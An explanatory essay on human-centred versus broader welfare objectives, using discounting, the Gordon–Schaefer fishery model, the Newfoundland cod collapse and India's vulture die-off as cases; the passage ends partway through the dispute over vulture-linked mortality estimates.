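# Human-centred and broader utility functions: does maximising human welfare neglect biodiversity and fish stocks?

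## What a human-centred objective counts and where it could go wrong

A human-centred objective ranks outcomes only by the welfare of present and future people. A broader objective also gives weight to animals, species or ecosystems for their own sake. Since the early 1970s philosophers, and later economists, have disputed whether a human-centred objective leads in the long run to ecological damage, such as collapsed fish stocks and extinctions, and whether a broader one would do better.

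Suppose a fleet can fish a stock of cod heavily or with restraint. In this invented example, heavy fishing gives people 10 units of welfare in this generation and 2 in the next, because few cod remain, while restraint gives 7 in each. Anyone who cares only about people, and equally about both generations, will choose restraint because it gives 14 units in total rather than 12. A ruined fishery is therefore weak evidence against human-centred goals, since it may only mean that nobody was pursuing one.

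### The welfare function

Economists would write the fleet's problem as a welfare function, a formula that turns the welfare of everyone who counts, at every date, into one number for a decision-maker to maximise. A simple version is:

W = Σₜ D(t) × Σᵢ w(i, t)

w(i, t) is the welfare of person i at date t, and the inner sum adds up the welfare of everyone alive at that date. D(t) is the discount factor, which is 1 for the present and usually smaller for later dates, so later welfare adds less to the total. The outer sum runs over all dates. Heavy fishing scores 10 + 2D and restraint scores 7 + 7D, where D is the discount factor for the next generation, so restraint scores higher when D is above 0.6.

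Each part of the formula involves a choice, starting with how to define welfare. *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals* (Budolfson and Spears, 2020) gives a widely used version in which a person's welfare is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). Here c is consumption in a very wide sense, including goods, services, health, leisure and whatever else the person values, priced at what they would pay for it. θ sets how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At θ = 1, where a logarithm replaces the fraction, an extra pound adds ten times as much welfare for someone with a tenth of the consumption. At θ = 2, it adds a hundred times as much. Adding up everyone's welfare with equal weight is also a choice, and some welfare functions give extra weight to the worst off instead.

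Under the summation sign, Budolfson and Spears print a small label restricting i to humans. That label is all that makes the function human-centred.

### Who or what else could count

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) gives the example of a wild plant, which has instrumental value if it supplies a medicine or people enjoy looking at it, but has intrinsic value only if it is worth something apart from all such uses. The human-centred function counts cod only inside w, as a source of food, wages and sport.

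A broader objective gives non-humans terms of their own:

W = Σₜ D(t) × [people(t) + a × animals(t) + b × other living things(t) + e × species and ecosystems(t)]

The weights a, b and e set how much each new term counts beside human welfare. With all three at zero the formula is human-centred again. Four views about who or what matters correspond, roughly, to different settings of the weights:

- Anthropocentrism is the view that only humans matter for their own sake, or, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* has it, that humans alone have moral standing. All three weights are zero. (Some writers also use the word for a weaker view, on which other things matter a little but human interests nearly always win.)
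- Sentientism is the view that every being able to feel matters for its own sake, and nothing else does. Only a is above zero.
- Biocentrism is the view that every living thing matters for its own sake, so b is above zero as well. The philosopher Paul Taylor held that each organism, down to the microbe, has a good of its own that people can further or damage. He framed this as a matter of duty and respect, which a term in a sum captures only in part.
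- Ecocentrism is the view that species and ecosystems, and not only individuals, matter for their own sake, which makes e positive. Its usual source is the American forester Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

Sentientism and biocentrism both count only individuals. A species can't feel and isn't an organism, so under either view the last two cod on Earth matter no more in themselves than any other two cod, and the extinction of cod matters only through its effects on other individuals. The formula needs the ecosystem term to count extinction as a loss in itself.

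Setting the weights is hard. Budolfson and Spears imagine climate change depriving one bird species of a million life-years. To compare this with human losses, an analyst has to know how much wellbeing such a bird is capable of relative to a person. If the bird's capacity were one hundredth of a person's (an invented figure), the loss would equal 10,000 human life-years. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, reviewed 73 publications on such problems and found several studies that scale animals' welfare by the number of neurons in each species, while others use weights that reflect people's ethical attitudes. They also describe an awkward result of adding up welfare, which is that breeding more farm animals raises W if the animals' lives are good on balance. Two research teams allowed farm animals only negative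 welfare, partly to avoid this result. Including ecosystems would first require a workable formula for ecosystem health.

A positive weight does not guarantee protection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a calculation that includes whales could still justify whaling if people gained more satisfaction from it than the whales lost.

### What "human-centred" does not mean

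Many criticisms of human-centred objectives actually apply to narrower aims, such as selfishness. W adds up everybody's welfare, so a skipper who takes the last cod for his own profit may well be lowering it. Governments also usually aim at less than the full objective. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's guide to judging public projects, defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. A fully human-centred objective would also count foreign fishermen and their families.

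A human-centred objective need not be short-sighted, because future generations are people too. How much their welfare counts depends on the discount factor, D(t). If D(t) equals 1 at every date, a human-centred planner would give a cod meal in 2200 the same weight as one tonight, provided it did the diner as much good.

A human-centred objective can include more than profit or gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces, although critics often equate it with one or the other. HM Treasury's definition of social value includes health, security, the climate and the environment alongside financial returns. Budolfson and Spears call it a confusion to think that standard policy analysis can value only wealth, but they concede that outside environmental policy, analysts very commonly look only at GDP. The critics are therefore right about a good deal of policy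 analysis as it is practised, and a defender of human welfare can share their complaint.

Profit is also misleading because it leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone who had no say in the decision that caused them. Budolfson and Spears give the example of smoke from British and American factories in the 1950s. The price of the goods did not include the harm to everyone who breathed the air. If the owners had had to compensate those people, some factories would have closed, and the cleaner air would have been worth more than the lost output. A cod boat imposes a similar cost on other boats, because every fish it lands is one fewer to breed. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm. In ordinary economics, however, only effects on people count as externalities, so the cod's own suffering is left out, however great it may be.

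Human-centred accounting can still include much of nature. Besides the value of using a species, economists recognise existence value, which is what people would give up so that a species or place continues to exist, even if they never use or see it. A World Bank blog post gives the example of New Zealanders and the kiwi. Existence value differs from intrinsic value because it would vanish if people stopped caring. Carlier and Treich (2020) object on similar grounds that economics treats animals as mere instruments even when it puts a price on human concern for them. These prices are also unreliable, because they often come from surveys in which respondents may overstate what they would pay, knowing they won't have to pay it.

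Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, surveyed a representative sample of Swedes, and the answers of a clear majority implied that animal welfare should count in its own right in public decisions, not only through people's feelings about it. A Swedish government that followed its citizens' ethical views would, it seems, have to give up a purely human-centred objective.

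### Discounting

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker marks down a future benefit when comparing it with a present one. A benefit B that arrives in t years has, at a rate r, the present value

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a cod stock will yield benefits worth £1 million in 30 years' time. The British government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in 2026, according to the University of York (2026). At 3%, the present value of those benefits is £1 million divided by 1.03 to the power of 30 (about 2.43), or £412,000. At the old rate it was £356,000. An official deciding whether to spend £400,000 today on saving the stock would have refused under the old rate and should agree under the new one.

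These are discounts on money, and most of the discount has nothing to do with caring less about future people. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which sets out the old rate, 2 of the 3.5 points are there because the Treasury expected people to grow richer and so gain less from an extra pound. Another point covers catastrophes and similar risks. Only the remaining 0.5 is pure time preference, which discounts future welfare merely because it is later. At that rate alone, welfare 30 years away counts for 86% as much as welfare today. If 30 years separate the fleet's two generations, D is then 0.86 and restraint wins comfortably. Pure time preference would have to exceed about 1.7% a year before heavy fishing came out ahead. Economists have debated how to justify any particular rate mainly in relation to climate policy.

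The value of a future fish depends on its relative price as well as the discount rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the independent review that preceded the British cut, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend using the same rate for environmental projects as for others and accounting for nature's growing scarcity through its price. Suppose that wild cod became 2% more valuable every year relative to other goods. The £1 million benefit would grow to £1.81 million by year 30, and its present value at 3% would be £746,000 instead of £412,000. An analyst who leaves out this price increase undervalues the stock even if the discount rate is correct.

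### Five sources of ecological damage

Suppose now that the fleet fishes heavily and the cod collapse. At least five different things could lie behind it.

1. Nobody is maximising the objective. Restraint would have served people better, by 14 to 12, but each skipper kept the gains from his own catch while most of the cost fell on others. The problem is at its worst under open access, where anyone may harvest a resource and nobody can exclude others. The collapse of the Newfoundland cod is a test of how much this explains.
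2. Nobody knows of the harm. The managers want what is best for people, but they believe that heavy fishing will leave the next generation with 6 units of welfare when the true figure is 2. Heavy fishing then seems to win by 16 to 14. Better values would not have helped them, and better science might have. India lost most of its vultures to a danger that nobody had foreseen, which makes the birds a good case for examining this.
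3. Decision-makers discount the future. They have all the figures right and apply a factor below 0.6 to the next generation. The hunting of the blue whale and the economics of climate change both turn on this choice.
4. Decision-makers treat nature as replaceable. They know that the cod will go, and they enter the loss in the accounts as made good by chicken, or by new roads and harbours. Whether that is a mistake depends on substitutability, meaning how far other goods can make up for the loss of a natural one. The Dasgupta Review, a study of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury, tries to repair the accounts at this point.
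5. Non-humans do not count. Every figure is correct, the next generation has full weight, and heavy fishing is still better for people, by 15 to 14, say. A sound calculation has then condemned the cod and whatever fed on them.

Of the five faults, only the exclusion of non-humans comes from human-centredness itself, and it is a fault only if non-humans matter for their own sake, which anthropocentrists deny. The other four could also lead a planner with a broader objective to empty the sea. A planner devoted to seabirds may not know what is killing them, or may discount the next century's seabirds to almost nothing. The the clearest tests of the exclusion are cases in which human welfare gives little or no reason to protect nature: a thought experiment about the last person on Earth, American law on endangered species, and a cull of one owl species to save another. Designers of AI systems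 also have to choose what to count when they specify a system's objective.

In practice the sources overlap, and replaceability is especially hard to separate from the exclusion of non-humans. If chicken fully replaces cod for people, they lose nothing when the cod stock collapses, and any remaining objection to the collapse has to be for the sake of the fish, the species or the sea.

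## Newfoundland cod: overfishing that made people worse off

Northern cod, the stock that lives off eastern Newfoundland and southern Labrador, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Fleets landed 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery because so few cod were left, and the closure lasted 32 years. Nearly four decades before the closure, an economist had explained how fishermen can end up in this position without anyone wanting it.

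In the early 1950s the Canadian government asked H. Scott Gordon, an economist in Ottawa, why the country's Atlantic fishermen stayed so poor. Mitchell (1993), in *The Development of the Economics of Fisheries*, treats his answer as the start of fisheries economics. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that fishing grounds earned no rent, the surplus above the cost of fishing. Nobody owned the grounds, so newcomers kept arriving until the surplus was gone. Three years later the biologist Milner Schaefer supplied an equation for the growth of fish stocks, and the two were combined in what became known as the Gordon–Schaefer model.

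### The Gordon–Schaefer model

Let S be the size of the stock in tonnes, K the most that the waters can support, and g the growth rate of a small stock. The stock then grows each year by

growth = g × S × (1 − S/K)

Suppose, for illustration, that g = 0.4 and K = 3 million tonnes. The stock adds little when it is near zero, because few fish are breeding, or near 3 million tonnes, because food and space run short. Growth peaks at half of K, or 1.5 million tonnes, where the stock adds 300,000 tonnes a year. A fleet can take that much every year without shrinking the stock. Biologists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

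What the fleet actually catches depends on its effort and on the stock:

catch = q × E × S

E is effort, here the number of boats, and q is the share of the stock that one boat takes in a year. If the stock halves, each boat catches half as much for the same fuel and wages. A boat that costs c a year to run, and sells its fish at a price p per tonne, therefore breaks even when the stock is

S₀ = c / (p × q)

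Suppose this break-even stock is 0.6 million tonnes. Under open access, boats keep joining while the stock is above that level, because fishing is profitable, and some leave if it falls below. The stock settles at 0.6 million tonnes, where it grows by 192,000 tonnes a year. The fleet catches all of that growth and nobody makes a profit. No skipper can improve matters alone, since any fish he leaves to breed is available to the next boat. Mitchell describes this as an infinite discount rate on future harvests, meaning that even a skipper who cares a great deal about next year has to fish as if he didn't.

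A single owner of the whole stock would take into account what each boat costs the others. At break-even, catching a tonne costs exactly its price, and the cost falls in proportion as fish become more plentiful, so at any stock S it is p × S₀/S. Multiplying the margin on each tonne by the yearly growth gives

profit = p × g × (S − S₀) × (1 − S/K)

Profit is zero at S₀ and zero again at K, where the fleet catches nothing. The curve between them is a symmetrical parabola, so it peaks halfway, at (0.6 + 3)/2 = 1.8 million tonnes. With a price of £1,000 a tonne and 1,000 boats under open access, the outcomes are:

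| | Stock (tonnes) | Boats | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0.6 million | 1,000 | 192,000 | £192m | £192m | £0 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 1.5 million | 625 | 300,000 | £300m | £120m | £180m |
| Single owner, no discounting | 1.8 million | 500 | 288,000 | £288m | £96m | £192m |

The owner uses half as many boats as the open-access fleet and lands 50% more cod. The halving is a general result of the model. In a worked example in *Bioeconomic Models*, a chapter from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, open access attracts 578 vessels, although 289 would earn the most. The owner also leaves more cod in the sea than a manager who wants the largest possible catch, because fish cost less to catch when they are plentiful. An owner who discounts future profits keeps fewer fish, which matters most for slow-growing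 animals such as whales.

Maximising an owner's profit may not maximise everyone's welfare, since halving the fleet would put half the crews out of work. The model allows for this by including in c what the crews could have earned elsewhere, which may be close to nothing in a village with one fish plant and no other employer. In the extreme case, where boats, crews and fuel cost society nothing, the best stock for people is the one that gives the biggest catch, 1.5 million tonnes. A planner who cares only about people should therefore aim for a stock between 1.5 and 1.8 million tonnes, depending on what else the crews could do, because no assumption about jobs would justify a stock of 0.6 million.

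The model predicts that even open access will not wipe out the fish, because boats stop going out once the catch no longer pays. FAO adds that this is true only if the break-even stock is large enough to sustain itself. The model also treats the sea's capacity and the fleet's technology as fixed, but both changed off Newfoundland.

### The collapse

In the 1950s boats took roughly 270,000 tonnes of northern cod a year. European factory trawlers arrived in the 1960s and tripled the catch. Canada could not yet enforce a 200-mile fishing zone, and Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, describes the fishery of those years as practically open access. By 1978 the catch had fallen to 138,500 tonnes.

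Canada had by then taken control of the waters out to 200 miles, and the stock partly recovered in the 1980s. From this point open access no longer fully explains the overfishing, because the government set a limit on the total catch every year. The limit was far too high. It was 266,000 tonnes in 1988, according to *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026), and in some years before the collapse the catch was more than half of all the cod by weight, according to The Conversation. Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University in St. John's, told Forward that the recognised standard for sustainable fishing is about 20%.

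Ministers accepted such limits partly because their scientists had overestimated the stock. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, traced part of the error to using trawlers' catch rates to measure the stock. The Gordon–Schaefer model is built on the same assumption, that a boat's catch rises and falls with the stock. But cod gather in dense shoals, and well-equipped crews kept finding those shoals as cod grew scarce elsewhere.

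Jake Rice, who joined the Canadian fisheries department in 1982 to study northern cod, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in the assessments of 1985 and 1986. Offshore trawlers were doing better than ever, while inshore fishermen, who wait for the cod to come to the coast in summer, had some of their worst seasons in a generation. By 1990 the scientists were more certain of the decline but still disagreed about the cause. They had suspected foreign boats, then seals, then unreported catches.

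On 2 July 1992 the government stopped commercial fishing for northern cod. About 30,000 people lost their work, which Forward calls the largest layoff in Canadian history. Young people left to find jobs elsewhere, and the province's population eventually fell by 10%. Dwan Street, who leads the fishermen's union, remembers the plant in her home town of Port Union employing about 1,000 people before the closure and 200 after it reopened to process shrimp. Unemployment insurance kept many households going. Barry Darby, a fisherman and retired teacher, recalls that villages looked tidier because men who used to spend the summer at sea now had time to paint their houses.

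Small inshore fisheries continued in most years. The catches listed in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) average about 11,000 tonnes a year between 2016 and 2023, about 4% of the annual catch in the 1950s. That is far worse than the open-access outcome in the model, where the fleet keeps catching two thirds of what the single owner would.

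Snow crab became the mainstay of Newfoundland's fishing industry after the cod collapsed, and in 2025 it brought in 708 million Canadian dollars, against 62 million for northern cod. This doesn't show that the collapse was good policy, even if the cod had been keeping the crab down and the province lost little or even gained. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's scientists found that growth in shellfish did not make up for the lost weight of cod and other fish at the time, and Port Union's jobs never came back. Researchers also expect warming water to drive the crab north. A planner who wanted more crab could have fished the cod down gradually and kept a decent stock in reserve.

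### Overfishing, cold water and capelin

Cod were also dying from causes other than fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada links the collapse of the wider ecosystem in the late 1980s and early 1990s to extreme cold as well as overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that is cod's main prey, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its earlier numbers. Using a model, the department estimates that the natural death rate of cod aged five and over, from all causes except fishing, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are continuous rates, so without fishing about 67% of the fish would survive a year at 0.4, but only 8% at 2.5.

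Natural deaths were highest around the time fishing stopped, which is evidence against blaming fishing alone. This also helps to explain why a closure that fishermen expected to last a few years lasted three decades. The estimate should be treated with some caution. The scientists say they do not fully understand what drives the large swings in natural deaths, and any hidden catch missed by the model's correction for misreporting would be counted as natural death.

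The earlier decline, from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, is easier to attribute. Until the collapse, the stock produced a surplus, which is the growth left over after natural deaths, so it could shrink only if people caught more than that surplus. Fishing therefore caused the earlier decline. In the early 1990s the surplus collapsed, and then cold, hunger and fishing all reduced the stock.

A well-run fishery would also have gone through the cold years, but with more cod and a fleet that took a smaller share of them. Nobody can say how much of that larger stock would have survived. Rice thinks that near-zero fishing mattered more to the later recovery than anything else. Overfishing seems to have caused the first decline, left the stock exposed to the second, and made the second worse.

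### Recovery, and a change of definition

The department sorts fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. In 2023 its scientists revised their model of northern cod, adding survey data back to 1954 and information about capelin, and concluded that the stock had been less productive in the past than they had believed. A less productive stock counts as recovered at a smaller size. They therefore lowered the limit of the critical zone from about 790,000 tonnes of spawning fish to about 260,000 (Schijns, 2025, *Canada Needs a Reality Check on Northern Cod "Recovery"*), which moved northern cod out of that zone without any change in the number of fish.

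The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. It raised the quota to 38,000 in 2025 and to 59,000 in June 2026.

By then the scientists had upgraded the stock again, to the healthy zone. They estimate that there were 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod at the start of 2026, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000, and a 70% probability that the stock is above the healthy line. That line is set at 80% of the stock size that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, and the critical limit at 40%. The published ratios imply that the limit is now about 238,000 tonnes and the healthy line about 475,000. The stock would still be in the critical zone under the old limit of 790,000 tonnes.

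The scientists concede much of this. They list among their uncertainties that lower reference points have made the stock's status improve between assessments by more than the change in biomass would support. They also left out all tagging data since 2020 because fishermen were returning fewer tags than the size of the catch implied, and nobody yet knows why. They have lowered their estimate for the start of 2025 from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000.

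Even so, the spawning stock of cod grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026, according to the new figures, as the water warmed and capelin became more abundant.

Schijns, a scientist at the conservation group Oceana Canada, wrote in 2025 that the stock was about half as large as in the productive years from 1954 to 1970, and that capelin were at 16% of their historical abundance. She wanted catches held to around 13,000 tonnes. When the quota rose in 2026, Oceana Canada renewed its objections in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, said it remained concerned about the stock's long-term future.

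Rice replies to such critics that the ocean has changed and the stock can no longer reach the old target. In 2025 he was very confident that no management could make the stock substantially larger under the conditions of the time. A year later the estimate of its size was a fifth higher, so the stock may be able to grow more than he thought, though the ranges around the two estimates overlap.

Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the total harvest rate under the new quota, including recreational fishing, at 12%, which is about 65,000 tonnes. For a catch close to that, scientists project a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now and a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical zone, compared with 21% and 1% with no fishing. The projections assume average amounts of capelin and make no allowance for another capelin crash,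 the risk one would most want to know about after 1991. On these numbers, the quota carries a small risk of disaster and a considerable risk that the recovery stalls. The government expects it to raise the landed value of the catch from 75 million Canadian dollars in 2025 to as much as 200 million in a good market.

Both sides of this dispute appeal to human interests. Schijns cites an Oceana Canada analysis in which a fully rebuilt fishery would create 16 times as many jobs within a decade and five times as much economic value. These figures come from a campaigning group and assume the stock can rebuild, which Rice doubts. But if they are even roughly right, a planner who values only human welfare and is willing to wait should side with the conservationists in supporting a lower quota.

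Two neighbouring stocks have had no such recovery. *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026) reported in November that the future of commercial fishing on Newfoundland's south coast is in question. The government has ruled out a commercial fishery for northern Gulf cod until at least 2029.

### Overfishing worldwide, and remedies for open access

The FAO's latest global report, from June 2026, classes 37.6% of fish stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The FAO's review a year earlier gave 35.5%. A stock counts as overfished if it is below 80% of the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, as Down To Earth's *Deep-sea species, migratory sharks under significant pressure due to unsustainable fishing* explains. Under its new reference points, northern cod is probably not overfished by that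 test.

A stock just below the line is far from collapse. In the illustration, the line is at 1.2 million tonnes. At that level the fleet can still catch 288,000 tonnes a year, as much as the single owner catches from a stock of 1.8 million tonnes, but it needs 750 boats instead of 500. When a stock is mildly overfished, people therefore lose mainly through wasted effort and a smaller margin of safety, and a shortage of fish becomes the main loss only when the stock is badly depleted.

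Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that insufficient management is the biggest problem, more so than illegal fishing. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies seafood, likewise describes a stark gap between effectively managed fisheries, which tend to have healthy stocks, and the rest. Large and valuable stocks also do better than small ones, and 72.6% of the world's assessed catch by weight comes from sustainable stocks. Barange says that a valuable stock such as tuna attracts money for management, whereas the cost of managing low-value fish such as Senegalese sardinella would be crippling. This complicates the case against open access. If managing a stock costs people more than the fish are worth to them, a human-centred planner may rightly leave it overfished.

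Most people know the problem of open access from the biologist Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which proposed state coercion as the remedy. Karpoff (2021) thinks the essay is conceptually flawed and prefers the earlier account by Gordon and other economists, who looked to property rights. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offered a third answer. One case in her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the inshore fishery of Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen draw lots for fishing spots and rotate through them during the season. The fishing ground is a commons, but it isn't open access, because the fishermen decide who may fish and where. Such an arrangement works among neighbours but would have been hard to reach among the trawler fleets of a dozen countries.

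A low enough limit on the total catch protects the fish, but fishermen can still waste money competing for it. Gordon noticed this in the Pacific halibut fishery, where the authorities capped the total and fishermen raced for the biggest part of it with ever more expensive gear. Catch shares are meant to stop the race by giving each boat or company a fixed fraction of the total, which it can often sell, so that it gains nothing by fishing faster than its neighbour. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries that used such shares with about 11,000 that did not, from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, the proportion that had collapsed was about half as high among those with shares. Governments had not picked the 121 at random, so part of the difference may reflect better management in general.

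Catch shares did not save northern cod. In the early 1980s Canada divided its offshore quota among fishing companies, but the stock still collapsed because the shares were fractions of a total that was much too large. Shares can also leave a few owners in control of a fishery, which a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would count as a harm. In 2026 the government reserved 70% of the quota for inshore boats.

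Subsidies make open access worse. If taxpayers covered a third of the fleet's costs in the illustration, the break-even stock would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 million tonnes, more boats would go out, and the yearly catch would drop from 192,000 tonnes to about 139,000. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since September 2025, bans support for illegal fishing, for fishing on unregulated parts of the high seas, and for fishing overfished stocks unless the money comes with measures to rebuild them. The 2022 text has no general limits on subsidies that enlarge fleets because negotiators could not agree on them.

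A broader objective would not have saved the cod in the 1960s, because no objective governed the fishery and nobody could have carried one out. In the 1980s, a minister who valued cod for their own sake would have had the same inflated estimates as his colleagues, although he might have insisted on a wider margin for error. Overfishing off Newfoundland did not maximise human welfare, and concern for human welfare alone was reason enough to catch far less. The human-centred and broader objectives lead to different policies only at much larger stocks. The single owner in the illustration still removes 1.2 of the 3 million tonnes that the sea could hold, and anyone who values the ecosystem for its own sake, or who counts the welfare of each fish, may well think that too much.

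## India's vultures: do human and ecological interests converge?

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. Over 95% of them died in a few years in the late 1990s, the fastest collapse of any bird species on record, and nobody could explain it until 2004. Frank and Sudarshan (2024) estimate in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* that the loss of the birds caused about 100,000 human deaths a year. Some philosophers would expect such a result, because they hold that a policy that serves people in the long run will usually protect nature too.

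### How a painkiller killed the vultures

Vultures eat only carrion. They can strip a cow to the bone within 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria they swallow. They had plenty to eat in India because Hindus do not eat cows and Muslims do not eat animals that have died naturally, so farmers relied on the birds to clear away carcasses. Frank and Sudarshan roughly estimate that 40 million vultures would have eaten the equivalent of 27 million cows a year.

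Diclofenac has been a common painkiller for people since the 1970s. Its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian manufacturers began selling cheap versions, and from about 1994 farmers gave it to their cattle. The drug did not harm the cattle, but traces remained in the carcasses of treated animals, and vultures that ate even a small residue developed kidney failure and died within weeks.

Observers at Keoladeo National Park, outside Delhi, recorded 353 nesting pairs of vultures in 1984. In 1996 they found half as many, with dead birds hanging from the trees, and by 1999 there were none, according to a 2023 working paper by Frank and Sudarshan. When Vibhu Prakash of the Bombay Natural History Society told colleagues about the losses, they reported the same pattern, which each had thought was happening only at his own site. Nobody kept a regular national count, because vultures had always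 seemed too numerous to need one. People suspected a new disease, pesticides, and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries. In 2004 a team led by Lindsay Oaks identified a less obvious cause, diclofenac, a drug that doctors prescribed all over the world. The team examined dead vultures and gave the drug to live ones.

The Indian government banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, but surveys up to 2018 found farmers still using it, sometimes using doses meant for people. A few thousand vultures survive. They would recover slowly even without the poison, because a vulture takes five years to mature and lays only one or two eggs a year.

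Until 2004 the damage came from ignorance, so even a farmer who wanted only the best for his neighbours had no reason to withhold the drug. Since then the damage has been an externality. The leading alternative, meloxicam, costs about the same but takes roughly four hours to work instead of 15 minutes, and a farmer who chooses the faster drug bears almost none of the harm from a vulture's death.

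A broader objective might have given officials a reason to monitor the birds and so helped them discover sooner that diclofenac was poisonous to them, although nobody would have known this in 1994. Field biologists noticed the collapse in vulture numbers within a few years. Its effect on human deaths went almost unexamined for much longer, apart from a rough 2008 estimate of rabies deaths.

### The effect on human deaths

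No record showed how many vultures each district had before 1994. Frank and Sudarshan used range maps from BirdLife International, a conservation organisation, to work out how much of each district lay within the ranges of the three species that diclofenac nearly wiped out. They sorted the districts into three bands and classed the upper two as highly suitable for vultures. Of the 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005, 75 were highly suitable and 78 were less so. They then compared the two groups before and after the drug arrived, a method known as difference-in-differences:

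effect = change in death rate in highly suitable districts − change in death rate in the other districts

Suppose that the yearly death rate rose from 4.2 to 4.7 per 1,000 people in the suitable districts and stayed at 5.3 in the others. The estimated effect would be 0.5 per 1,000. The two groups can start at different levels, as long as their death rates would have changed by the same amount if the vultures had lived.

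The rates moved in parallel from 1988 to 1993. By 1996, when the vultures' decline became widely known, the suitable districts had 0.65 more deaths per 1,000 people than if the rates had stayed parallel, and by 2005 they had 1.4 more. Some of that gap may reflect other changes in particular states, so Frank and Sudarshan prefer an estimate that allows each state its own trend: 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year from 2000 to 2005, or 4.7% of the national death rate of 10.2 per 1,000.

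They convert this into 104,386 extra deaths a year. Applying 0.48 per 1,000 to their whole sample of 430 million people would give about 206,000 deaths, so the published total seems to cover only about 217 million people, presumably those in the highly suitable districts. They value each death at $665,000, an Indian figure for the value of a statistical life, which economists typically derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The total is $69.4 billion a year.

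If rotting carcasses were to blame, deaths should have risen most where there was a lot of livestock. Frank and Sudarshan show in an appendix that, among districts suited to vultures, the death rate rose by 0.62 per 1,000 more in those with a lot of livestock than in those with little. In the other districts, livestock made almost no difference.

The evidence on how people died is weaker. Dogs and rats also eat carrion, but they leave flesh to rot and they spread disease. National sales of rabies vaccine, which doctors give after a bite, rose sharply after 1996. Officials first counted feral dogs systematically in 2012. Districts suited to vultures had more of them, but may already have had more in 1990. In the towns of those districts, faecal bacteria in the water more than doubled compared with elsewhere. Dissolved oxygen, which falls when flesh decays in water, dropped by 7% to 12%, depending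 on the comparison. The water readings are patchy, and Frank and Sudarshan put more weight on the direction of the change in bacteria than on its size.

### More deaths or better records?

The estimate depends heavily on which other trends the comparison controls for. The table gives the main results for 2000–05, including results for a larger sample that adds districts with incomplete records. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

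| Districts | Other trends allowed for | Extra deaths per 1,000 people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Yearly changes in each of India's six zones | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.63 |
| 153 | The same, plus a steady trend in each state (preferred) | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| 150 | Yearly changes in each state | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| 324 | Yearly changes in each zone | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| 324 | The same, plus a steady trend in each state | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
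| 314 | Yearly changes in each state | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.44 |

Even the preferred estimate has an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 173,000 deaths a year. In the larger sample, the estimated effect is no longer distinguishable from zero after allowing for state trends, although the estimates for towns alone stay at about 0.6 and clearly above zero. Frank and Sudarshan argue that their figures are, if anything, too low, because the less suitable districts lost vultures too. They also checked the simplest version of the result by leaving out districts and states one at a time and by randomly reassigning districts to the two groups 1,000 times, and neither a single place nor chance could explain it.

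But random reassignment cannot detect faulty records, and India's civil registry missed about half of all deaths. In *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?* (November 2024), Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues argue that registration was improving and that this could be mistaken for extra mortality. The suitable districts began with 4.2 registered deaths per 1,000 people. If their true rate was close to the national 10.2, the registry was recording 41% of deaths. A rise to 46% would then have produced the whole preferred estimate without any additional deaths, provided registration did not improve in the other districts. States run the registers, so allowing for state trends removes part of this problem, but registration may also have improved faster in some districts than in others within the same state.

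Dalvi and colleagues, some of whom work in vulture conservation, reanalysed the data. Districts with low registered death rates at the start tended to have the largest increases later, as one would expect if their registration of deaths was improving. After adjusting for this, they found no significant correlation between vulture habitat and the change in death rates. When they compared districts within single states, deaths rose more in those with better vulture habitat in 4 of 10 comparisons for 2003 and 6 of 11 for 2005, about what chance would produce.

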